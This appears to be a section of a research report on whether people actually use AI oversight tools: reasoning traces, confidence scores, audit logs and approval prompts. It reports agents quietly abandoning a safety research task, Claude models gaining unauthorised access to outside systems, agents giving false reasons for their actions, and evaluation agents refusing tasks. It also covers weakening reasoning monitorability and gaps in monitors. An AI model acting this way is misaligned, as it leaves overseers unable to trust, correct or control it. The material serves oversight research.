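Encouraging people to read more of the reasoning would be worthwhile only if readers found mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether they do, with 50 people recruited mainly from university classes. They used GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and presented the solutions in six formats. They kept only the problems GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six. For the error-finding task, they planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a false premise, and asked participants to name the faulty step if they thought there was one.

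One format gave a direct answer, and another showed plain step-by-step reasoning. More elaborate formats showed several attempts and a majority vote, a plan followed by its execution, a series of sub-problems, or a general template applied to the case. After a separate problem, participants rated whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a five-point scale where 1 meant they definitely would.

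| Format | Voted most helpful | Error noticed | Right step named | False alarms | Verification rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 1.84 |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 of 50 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 2.44 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 of 50 | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 2.30 |
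| Plan, then execution | 13 of 50 | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 2.64 |
| Series of sub-problems | 11 of 50 | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 2.46 |
| General template | 7 of 50 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 2.48 |

Participants nearly always noticed that something was wrong, whatever the format, though Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as noticing, which slightly inflates the figures. The formats differed more in whether people could locate the error. Among those who named a step, 95% chose the right one with plain reasoning and 57% with the plan format, although the plan format received the most votes for overall helpfulness. False alarms, in which a participant saw an error in a correct solution, were most common with sub-problems, the format that participants most often credited with making errors easy to locate.

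Lim and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer formats that serve them worse holds for plans, but the overall pattern is weaker. Plain reasoning, which performed best, came joint second in the vote, and the sub-problem format helped people locate errors almost as well. The counts are also small, with two false alarms for the best format and five for the worst.

Participants rated their desire to verify highest for a direct answer and lowest for one that came with a plan. Displayed reasoning might therefore reassure people in the way that unopened citations do. However, the differences were under one point, and participants were only stating an intention. People who have followed the steps may also have good reason to verify less, because following them is already a form of checking.

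The near-perfect detection is probably a poor guide to everyday use. Participants had instructions to look for errors, so *u* in the earlier formula was 1 by design. The study measured *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error, for readers who suspected there might be one. The solutions were also very short.

### When the trace is too long to follow

The solutions in Lim and colleagues' experiment averaged fewer than four steps. Chen and colleagues tested an error-detection method on 13 traces that had between 28 and 154 steps, counting each sentence as a step. At 20 words a sentence and 250 words a minute, a 150-step trace takes 12 minutes to read once. Few people would spend that long on an answer they could get in seconds, particularly if they turned to the chatbot to save time.

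Length also makes a trace harder to judge. When Chen and colleagues gave their nine experienced users a flawed trace to diagnose, several described it as too long or lacking a summary. Four could not work out which premises supported which conclusions, because the model kept correcting itself and changing direction. A participant in the *ReTrace* study compared raw reasoning to "a book without chapters". *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) attributes the strain to organising the text mentally while judging whether it is correct.

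Readers are unsure where to look even in short traces. Lim and colleagues asked participants which of four steps mattered most to the final answer, and agreement was low in every format. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people cannot agree on the most important of four steps, they will often miss it when they skim a trace of a hundred steps.

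Summaries shorten the reading but may leave out the sentence that contains the mistake. In the paint example, a summary might include the step of calculating the wall area but omit the height the model assumed. Chen and colleagues object that summaries remove context a reader needs to verify the reasoning. Several research groups are trying to reorganise traces so that readers can navigate them without losing the detail.

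### When the trace leaves out the real reason

Even when people read the trace patiently, it may not describe what produced the answer. Johnson and colleagues cite experiments in which features of the input steered a model towards certain answers, and its accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The model's written reasoning remained fluent and plausible but never mentioned these features.

For example, suppose a manager asks an AI system whether a supplier's contract allows early termination, and mentions hoping that it does. The system says yes, and its trace cites two clauses and a common legal principle. The manager reads the whole trace and finds it persuasive. But if the system answered yes because of that hope, it might have found equally persuasive reasons for "no" had the manager wanted to keep the supplier. The trace would not reveal this, and reading it could make the manager more confident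 in the answer.

How much hidden influences matter depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing what led the model to write it, because the proof is valid if every step follows. A model's review of a contract is harder to check, because the manager reading it would also need to know which clauses the model passed over. Hidden influences matter most when the overseer wants to predict what a system will do next. If an agent gives a false reason for deleting one file, that reason will do little to help its overseer predict which file it will delete later.

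One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that, 10% of the time, an agent was wrong about why it had done something, and added that it sounded so confident that the user could not tell. This is one person's impression, but it suggests why an experienced developer might prefer to look at the code. A user who sees only a summary of the agent's reasoning is a step further removed, since even an accurate summary may describe a trace that does not reflect why the agent acted.

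### Automated readers

Whether people read traces may matter less now that other AI systems do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that when models reason in human language, developers can monitor that reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might not last. It is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government.

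An automated monitor can read every trace it receives because it does not get bored or pressed for time. People appear to read few traces, so monitors may well do most of the reading by now, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

This only partly makes up for human neglect. A monitor set up to detect sabotage is not designed to flag a wrong ceiling height, so the person buying the paint still has to catch that. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor may respond to worrying behaviour by triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. A human review still requires somebody to read the flagged material carefully, though there should be much less to read.

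Reading displayed reasoning is also becoming a less dependable way to monitor AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for AISI, reported that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One is models' need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40.

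Recent models are also better at controlling the content of their written reasoning when told to. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no data on how often it happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reached a similar view a month earlier. It found that better basic training improves a model's ability to solve problems without written steps, and that some later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Automated monitors can raise the use rate for traces to nearly 100%,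 but neither a monitor nor a person will find the decisive step in a trace if the model didn't write it down.

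## Whether people act on confidence scores

A long reasoning trace can take ten minutes to read, but a confidence display takes about a second. People don't have to open the display, so researchers can't measure its use by counting clicks. They need to measure whether it changes what people do.

People who act on confidence scores should check a larger share of answers as the stated confidence falls. For example, someone who checks 10% of the answers marked 95% confident and 60% of those marked 50% is using the score, while someone who checks 10% of both is not, even if they read the scores carefully. Rejecting a low-confidence answer or asking a colleague about it would also count as acting on the score.

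### What makes a score worth acting on

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. The table shows three invented systems that each gave 100 answers at every confidence level.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated system: right answers | Overconfident system: right answers | Uninformative system: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
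| 95% | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 70 |

The overconfident and uninformative systems are equally badly calibrated, as their scores are both off by 18 points on average. But the overconfident system is much more helpful to someone deciding what to check, because it gives lower scores to the riskier answers. Researchers call this discrimination. A score can be perfectly calibrated without it. If a system is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70%, its users know how much to trust it overall but not which answers to check.

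The quality of real confidence scores varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would average about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser.

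### Few chatbots show their confidence

Nobody seems to have published a survey of which current AI products display confidence. Most chatbots probably do not. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues wrote in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that users usually can't see a model's internal confidence and can judge it only from the model's language. A more recent review, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), reports that deployed models rarely express doubt without prompting. Chatbots carry general warnings that they can make mistakes, but the same warning under every answer doesn't help users choose which answers to check.

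Professional tools that sort cases into categories can provide confidence scores more easily, because their models can produce a percentage with each classification. For example, the pathologists in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* used a model that displayed this percentage.

Most chatbots don't show confidence scores, so *a* (the chance that the check is available) is close to zero unless the user thinks to ask how sure the model is.

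### Whether doubtful wording makes people check

Models may have useful information about their own reliability that never reaches the user. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, scoring each by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people scored about 0.6.

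The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates changed with the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants did not become better at answering the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. They had no specialist knowledge and were told to use what they knew and what the model told them, so a warning was of little use to them without a way to check the answer or a better one of their own.

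In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could check any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its answers without such phrases (75% against 81%) and got more questions right (73% against 64%).

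Participants in this group said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. But according to the logs, they clicked the AI's links on 10% of the hedged answers and 14% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The random hedges also contained no information about which answers were wrong, and participants were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers. The phrases probably made people warier in general. That helps when the AI is wrong half the time, but it could waste a lot of effort when the AI is nearly always right. The phrases also made people less willing to use the system, so vendors may not want them.

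The effect depends on the exact wording. Starting an answer with "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced with "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, and on those introduced with the similar phrase "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time.

### Numbers and highlighted words

Numerical scores have a weaker record. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, four of which were wrong, and logged every link click and web search. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

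The single score made no significant difference to how often people clicked or searched. The diagram reduced both. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group without scores, and searched on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without leaving the page. If so, it didn't improve their judgement, because their accuracy was no higher than that of the group without scores. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, so the scores may not have caused the drop in checking.

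One result favours the single score. People who saw it reported searching to check 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, whereas the group without scores showed no significant difference. The score may have helped people choose what to check, but not enough to raise their accuracy.

Highlighting uncertain words increased how often people agreed with the AI from 67% to 73%. This may be because readers assume that text without highlighting has passed a check, a risk described in *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages. Methods that detect errors through inconsistency between repeated answers are most likely to miss an error that the model makes every time.

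### Where doctors look and what they do

People can look at AI advice without following it, and eye tracking can help to distinguish the two. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, with four kinds of explanation, on a large screen and could change their prescription. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

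The doctors' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looking was at the recommendation itself, and very little was at the explanations.

The researchers measured influence by how far each doctor moved towards the advice. A doctor who planned to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would have moved a quarter of the way, for an influence of 0.25. They found no strong relationship between this figure and how much the doctors looked at the screen. The time doctors spent looking at an explanation also did not match how useful they later said it was.

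The study included only 19 doctors, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship, and the screen showed no confidence score. Still, the result is a reason not to treat looking at any display as evidence of using it, because a doctor may study a recommendation closely in order to reject it.

The pathology study gives more direct evidence about scores. Seeing the model's output raised agreement between pathologists from 0.73 to 0.81 (where 1 is perfect) when the model's confidence was high, but hardly changed it when confidence was low. One would expect this if pathologists followed the model when it was confident and otherwise used their own judgement. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, though, because a confident mistake by the model could lead them all to the same wrong diagnosis.

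### A score that is almost always high

Ignoring a score can be sensible. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked AI agents 41 questions, three times each, about a set of invented financial documents and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the agents had only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to search the full folder. The table shows, for two models, what would happen if a reader checked every answer scored below 90.

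| Model and documents | Answers to check | Errors among them | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, needed documents only | 0 of 123 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 5 of 123 | 4 | 26 |
| Fable 5, needed documents only | 26 of 123 | 8 | 13 |
| Fable 5, full folder | 37 of 118 | 14 | 23 |

Fable 5's confidence scores are worth using. With the full folder, checking the 37 answers with scores below 90 would cover 14 of the 23 errors, while checking 37 at random would cover about seven.

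GPT-5.6-sol's scores are useless for choosing which answers to check when the model has only the documents it needs. All 123 answers scored at least 90, with an average of 98.5, although only 83% were right. Unless small differences, such as 97 versus 99, are meaningful, a reader with time for 37 checks would have to choose at random and would find about six of the 21 errors, the same as with no score. Consulting the scores could not have changed this result, so the problem is the scores themselves. Believing them would be worse than ignoring them, because an average of 98.5 implies about two errors instead of 21.

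Four of the five answers that GPT-5.6-sol scored below 90 with the full folder were wrong. Five answers are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader who had learned to ignore the score would miss a rare low score that deserved attention.

Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the true error counts are probably lower. Many wrong answers still had high confidence under a provisional regrading.

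Other work suggests that unreliable confidence scores are common but not universal. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task. For five of them, stated confidence was either misleading or unrelated to whether the answer was right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked to give their confidence as a percentage choose a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

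### What happens when people believe a bad score

People often act on confidence scores, including when they shouldn't. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, see a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then answer again. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice (high for right, low for wrong), but by only two when the label was reversed. Each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

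The obvious remedy is to tell people when confidence scores are too high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* by asking people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time, but for one group its stated confidence averaged 80%. Only 26% of that group noticed that the scores were too high. The group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a group with accurate scores.

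In a second experiment, participants learned in advance how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy and saw feedback on practice questions. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not improve significantly. They seem to have concluded that the AI was less capable, although in principle they could have corrected for its overconfidence by lowering the scores.

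### Confidence in agents

An agent's confidence could help an overseer decide when to step in, but its usefulness depends on when it is measured. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence partway through a long task was a poor predictor of failure, and that confidence at the end was much better. When the researchers flagged every run with a final score below 0.9, 88% of the flagged runs had failed, and these runs accounted for 76% of all failures. With a threshold of 0.8, 95% of the flagged runs had failed, but they accounted for only 46% of all failures.

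An overseer would therefore gain little from watching the confidence score while the agent works, but quite a lot from reading it before accepting the result. It is still largely unknown whether overseers would act on the score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for user studies of which ways of showing an agent's uncertainty lead people to rely on the agent appropriately. Designers could avoid depending on the overseer's reaction by making a check compulsory when the final score is low.

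## Who reviews audit logs

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system may still find the mistake later in the audit log. The log typically contains the inputs the system received, the tools it called and what they returned, its outputs, any approvals that people gave, and the time of each event. It may also contain the reasoning trace. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covers inputs, tool calls and their results, outputs, and reasoning traces. The site does not mention approvals or times.

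Here is an invented log from an agent that manages a shop's orders.

| Time | Event | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Input | An employee's request to cancel any duplicate orders |
| 09:14:09 | Tool call | A search for open orders from one supplier |
| 09:14:11 | Tool output | Two orders for the same goods, due in March and in April |
| 09:14:15 | Approval | The employee's permission to cancel the April order |
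| 09:14:19 | Tool call | The cancellation |
| 09:14:21 | Output | A message that the agent has removed a duplicate |

The two orders were probably not duplicates, because they had different delivery dates. An employee who read only the final message would have no reason to doubt it, but the third log entry shows the mistake.

A log can also omit information a reviewer needs. This one does not show whether the employee saw the delivery dates before approving the cancellation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists an agent's tool calls but not the version of the policy that allowed them.

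### What logs are for

If someone at the shop reads the log that morning, they can reinstate the order before anyone misses it. Detecting trouble in time to act is the only use of a log that requires people to read entries before they know anything is wrong.

An audit log can be valuable even if nobody reads it for months. If the goods fail to arrive in April, someone can read the log for the first time then and still find out what happened.

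In 2026, Anthropic relied on stored records in this way after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are full records of what a model did in a session. The search missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. The evidence had been stored for about seven months. It was too late to stop the incident, but Anthropic could still notify the affected organisation and study the model's behaviour.

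This kind of investigation may be impossible without a log. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers safety failures inside the company. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an agent deleted a large number of tasks, and staff could not find out why because the records were missing.

Logs can also deter misconduct. An employee tempted to have an agent look up a neighbour's medical record may decide against it if the log would show who asked. This works only if misconduct has consequences and people expect somebody to read the log, or at least to consult it after a complaint. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log can serve as evidence when an organisation holds someone to account, but that somebody still has to ask questions and be able to demand a correction.

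### Duties to record and duties to review

The EU AI Act's rules on logs are mostly about recording and keeping them. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

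The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Article 12 links the logs to identifying risks and monitoring the system, and Article 26 requires organisations to monitor the systems they use. None of the three articles explicitly requires a person to read the logs at regular intervals, so an organisation could try to meet the monitoring duty by other means, such as tracking complaints, without anyone reading the logs.

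The rules under HIPAA, an American law that protects patients' health information, are more direct. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires organisations that hold electronic health information to have procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs. MUHC's *Information System Activity Review Overview*, from the University of Missouri's health system, explains that being able to log activity and reviewing the logs are separate requirements.

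The word "regularly" is open to interpretation. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (2017) says that the rule does not specify what to log or how often to review the logs. The department still calls regular review imperative, both after security incidents and during normal operations.

Organisations have to work out the details of log review themselves. The University of Rhode Island's policy (URI) requires its health units to decide who will review the records and what activity counts as significant. The units must document their reviews and keep that documentation for at least six years. Where possible, staff should not review the activity of their own accounts. An inspector can use the documentation to check whether any review took place, but not how carefully the reviewer read the records.

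### What is known about actual review

No study or industry survey seems to have measured how often people review the logs of AI systems. The closest evidence comes from interviews, public documents and a few incidents.

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials, each from a different agency. Few of the agencies had AI-specific requirements for logging or oversight. Project teams consulted data protection or security staff when something changed, for example when they began a project or started to process a new kind of data. The officials did not generally regard governance as continuing after a project was approved. Log review does not fit this arrangement well, because the entries that need attention appear after approval.

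The officials also described heavy workloads, which made overseeing imperfect software feel like one more burden. Oversight was generally well established only where a law required it, so an explicit duty to review logs might get them reviewed more often. These accounts come from six people in one country, all recruited through a course on AI in the public sector, so they don't establish how common any of this is.

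Public documents about agents describe how activity is recorded more often than how to respond to harm. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 such documents, 46 of them research papers. Records of the agent's activity were clearly visible in 37. Only two clearly described how to recover from a harmful action, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge it. The researchers favoured documents with detailed technical information, and companies may have procedures that they do not publish, so the counts do not show how often such procedures exist. They suggest, however, that anyone who finds a problem in a log may struggle to learn what to do next.

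Written evidence can go unread even when the people responsible are nearby. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an incident at the company in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety research project. One agent had concerns about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The researchers were following automated scores, which still looked normal. After three days somebody noticed that progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

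The researchers neglected the notebook because they had a convenient summary that showed no sign of trouble. The notebook was a working document rather than a formal audit log, but the same reason applies equally to logs. The agents had not tried to hide their decision, and reading the notebook once a day would probably have revealed it sooner.

In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle a case brought by the US health department. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records daily for a year. The department found that the group had failed to carry out the regular reviews of activity records that the law required, even though its own assessments had identified the risk. One enforcement case doesn't show how often hospitals usually review their activity records, since regulators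 hear about hospitals where something has gone wrong.

Hospital access logs are also easier to review than agent logs. A reviewer who sees that an employee opened a patient's file can ask whether that employee had any part in the patient's care. Software can answer much of that question by comparing the log with staff rotas and appointments. An agent's decision to delete a file or cancel an order is harder to judge, because whether it was right can depend on the task.

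### More entries than anyone can read

Even a diligent reviewer will soon run out of time. The daily workload is the number of agents times the number of actions each one takes per day times the time needed to read an entry. The following illustrative figures assume 15 seconds per entry and seven hours of reading a day.

| Agents | Actions per agent per day | Entries per day | Hours of reading | Reviewers needed |
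|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 83 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,167 | 595 |

At a small business with five agents, one person could read every entry in a morning. The company with 50 agents would need twelve full-time reviewers, who might cost more than the agents save. One reviewer could read 1,680 entries a day, or 8.4% of the total.

Fifteen seconds is also optimistic for anything complicated, because many entries make sense only alongside the ones before them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes tests that generate thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. The institute's researchers systematically analysed 6,390 transcripts and found problems such as agents refusing tasks and tools malfunctioning. If such problems go unnoticed, a failed test may look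 like evidence that the model lacks an ability.

### Reading a sample

The company with 50 agents could have its reviewer read 1,680 entries at random. How well this works depends on whether the fault repeats. If a fault affects 50 entries scattered through the day's logs, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is about 99%:

1 − (1 − 0.084)^50 ≈ 0.99

Sampling has only an 8.4% chance of catching a single disastrous deletion. It is therefore useful for discovering that agents routinely misread delivery dates, but it would probably miss the one agent that deletes the customer database.

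Entries chosen at random from all the logs also lack context. The reviewer could instead read the complete logs of about four agents, which would take the same time and make each action easier to judge. But if all 50 faulty entries came from one agent, the chance of seeing any of them would fall from 99% to about 8%.

In both cases, the chance of catching a fault is lower still, because the reviewer may read the entry without recognising the problem.

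### Letting software choose what people read

Automated triage uses software to read everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic used this method to widen its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

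People could not have done this search themselves. At one minute per transcript, a person reading for seven hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about a century to read the 9.2 million transcripts and more than 5,000 years to read the full set. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but a fairly weak test, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search.

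OpenAI uses triage continuously. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The layers start with probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and go on to AI reviewers and investigators. An earlier account, *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, reports that about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts that required human review, many of them during deliberate tests. A small team can read that many. SecurityBrief New Zealand adds that OpenAI sees a privacy benefit in showing people only the conversations that look problematic.

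Triage saves less time when most alerts are false. Suppose that four of the 20,000 daily entries in the earlier example are harmful, and that the monitor flags three of them along with 1% of the harmless entries. That makes about 203 alerts, which take nearly seven hours to review at two minutes each, so a false-alarm rate of 1% fills the reviewer's day. Only about one alert in 68 is real, and the reviewer never sees the fourth harmful entry.

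A quick review does not guarantee a quick response either. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run did not end until about two and a half hours after that. In the chain from an available check to a stopped error, there was little room to improve *u*, and the delay came at the last step, *r*. How much damage an agent could do in those hours depends on what it has permission to change.

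Triage also depends on the monitor running. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a classifier meant to detect dangerous biology requests did not run on one of the company's systems from May 2025 to April 2026. That system, used by about 50,000 contractors, handled 133 million conversations. Reviewers received no alerts from the classifier, but they would also have received none if it had been working and nobody had misused the system. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could later search them with another model and have people read 62 that the model rated high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

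*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by METR in October, described gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the gaps that affected its production safeguards. METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026).

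Reviewers can look for such gaps by reading a random sample of the entries that the monitor did not flag. If someone at the company with 50 agents reads 300 of these and finds none harmful, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged entries are harmful, provided that the reader would have recognised a harmful one. But 1% of nearly 20,000 entries is still almost 200 a day. After a clean sample of this size, the monitor is unlikely to be missing hundreds of harmful actions a day, but it could still be missing a few serious ones.

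## How carefully people answer approval prompts

People nearly always answer approval prompts, though not necessarily carefully, whereas they can leave an audit log unread for months. Most of the evidence on how carefully they answer comes from coding agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code.

### From request to answer

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent tries to run the program's tests. In Manual mode, where the user reviews the agent's actions, the software compares the command with its permission rules. Commands that only read files usually run immediately. Running the tests needs permission, so the agent stops and the screen shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and four possible answers, which Anthropic describes in its documentation.

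| Answer | This command | Later commands |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Runs | The agent asks again |
| Yes, and don't ask again | Runs | Matching commands run without a prompt |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Runs | A second AI model reviews actions instead of the user |
| No | Does not run | The agent stops, or carries on if the user adds a comment |

When a user chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Claude Code saves a rule that normally covers all future sessions in the same project. For file edits, the permission ends with the session. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar choice in Codex, the company's coding agent, where users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

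Users can also skip the prompts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a bypass mode in which nearly everything runs without a prompt. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing manual mode with auto mode as the usual starting point. Most of the figures below come from when users had to approve actions themselves unless they had chosen otherwise.

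### Approval and bypass rates

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

Users are much choosier about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval, so they clearly don't agree to everything the agent proposes. But the gap between 39% and 3% probably exaggerates the difference in attention. Rejecting a plan means telling Claude to keep planning and what to change, which a user might do over a matter of taste. People have less to disagree with in a request to run the tests.

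Approval rates also leave out commands that users have allowed to run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It's unclear whether the last two figures are percentages of all users, in which case almost half let the agent run practically any command, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about a quarter of all users do.

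Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both people who switched off nearly all prompts and people who only once stopped the prompts for a command like "npm test". A clearer figure is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

OpenAI has found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without an approval prompt. One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself in "yolo" mode, a common name for running with approval prompts turned off.

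### Why the approval rate proves so little

If five of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests, only half a percentage point less than someone who approves every request without reading it.

| Illustrative reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 995 of 1,000 (99.5%) | 5 of 5 |
| Never reads | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 0 of 5 |
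| Rejects all five dangerous requests and 25 harmless ones | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 5 of 5 |
| Rejects 30 harmless requests | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 0 of 5 |

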